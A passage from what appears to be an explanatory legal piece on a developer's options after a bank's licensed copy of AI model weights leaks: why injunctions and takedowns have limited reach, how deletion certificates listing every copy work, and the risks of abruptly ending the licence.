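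Injunctions don't work well against unidentified people spread across many countries. In *DVD Copy Control Association v. Bunner*, a trade group tried to stop people publishing code that defeated DVD copy protection. In 2004 a California appeals court reversed a preliminary injunction because the information had spread so widely that it was probably no longer a trade secret. Leaked weights could lose trade secret status in the same way. The developer can also send takedown notices to websites, as Meta did after the LLaMA leak, but those rely on copyright. Strangers who downloaded the file never agreed to the bank's contract.

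The developer could end the bank's licence and demand a deletion certificate. For customer data, Bridge and colleagues have an authorised officer sign the certificate, which states the categories of data deleted and the date. A certificate for weights should also list each server, backup, variant and contractor's copy, with supporting logs. An officer who has to sign this list is more likely to look for forgotten copies, and if the list is false, the developer has another legal claim.

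The certificate covers only copies that the bank knows about and controls. It doesn't prove that the contractor has no second drive, and it doesn't remove the copies online. Ending the licence could also suddenly leave the bank without fraud detection, while everyone who downloaded the leaked file could still run it. The developer might do better to let the bank return to hosted access or a sealed machine while they both investigate how the weights leaked.
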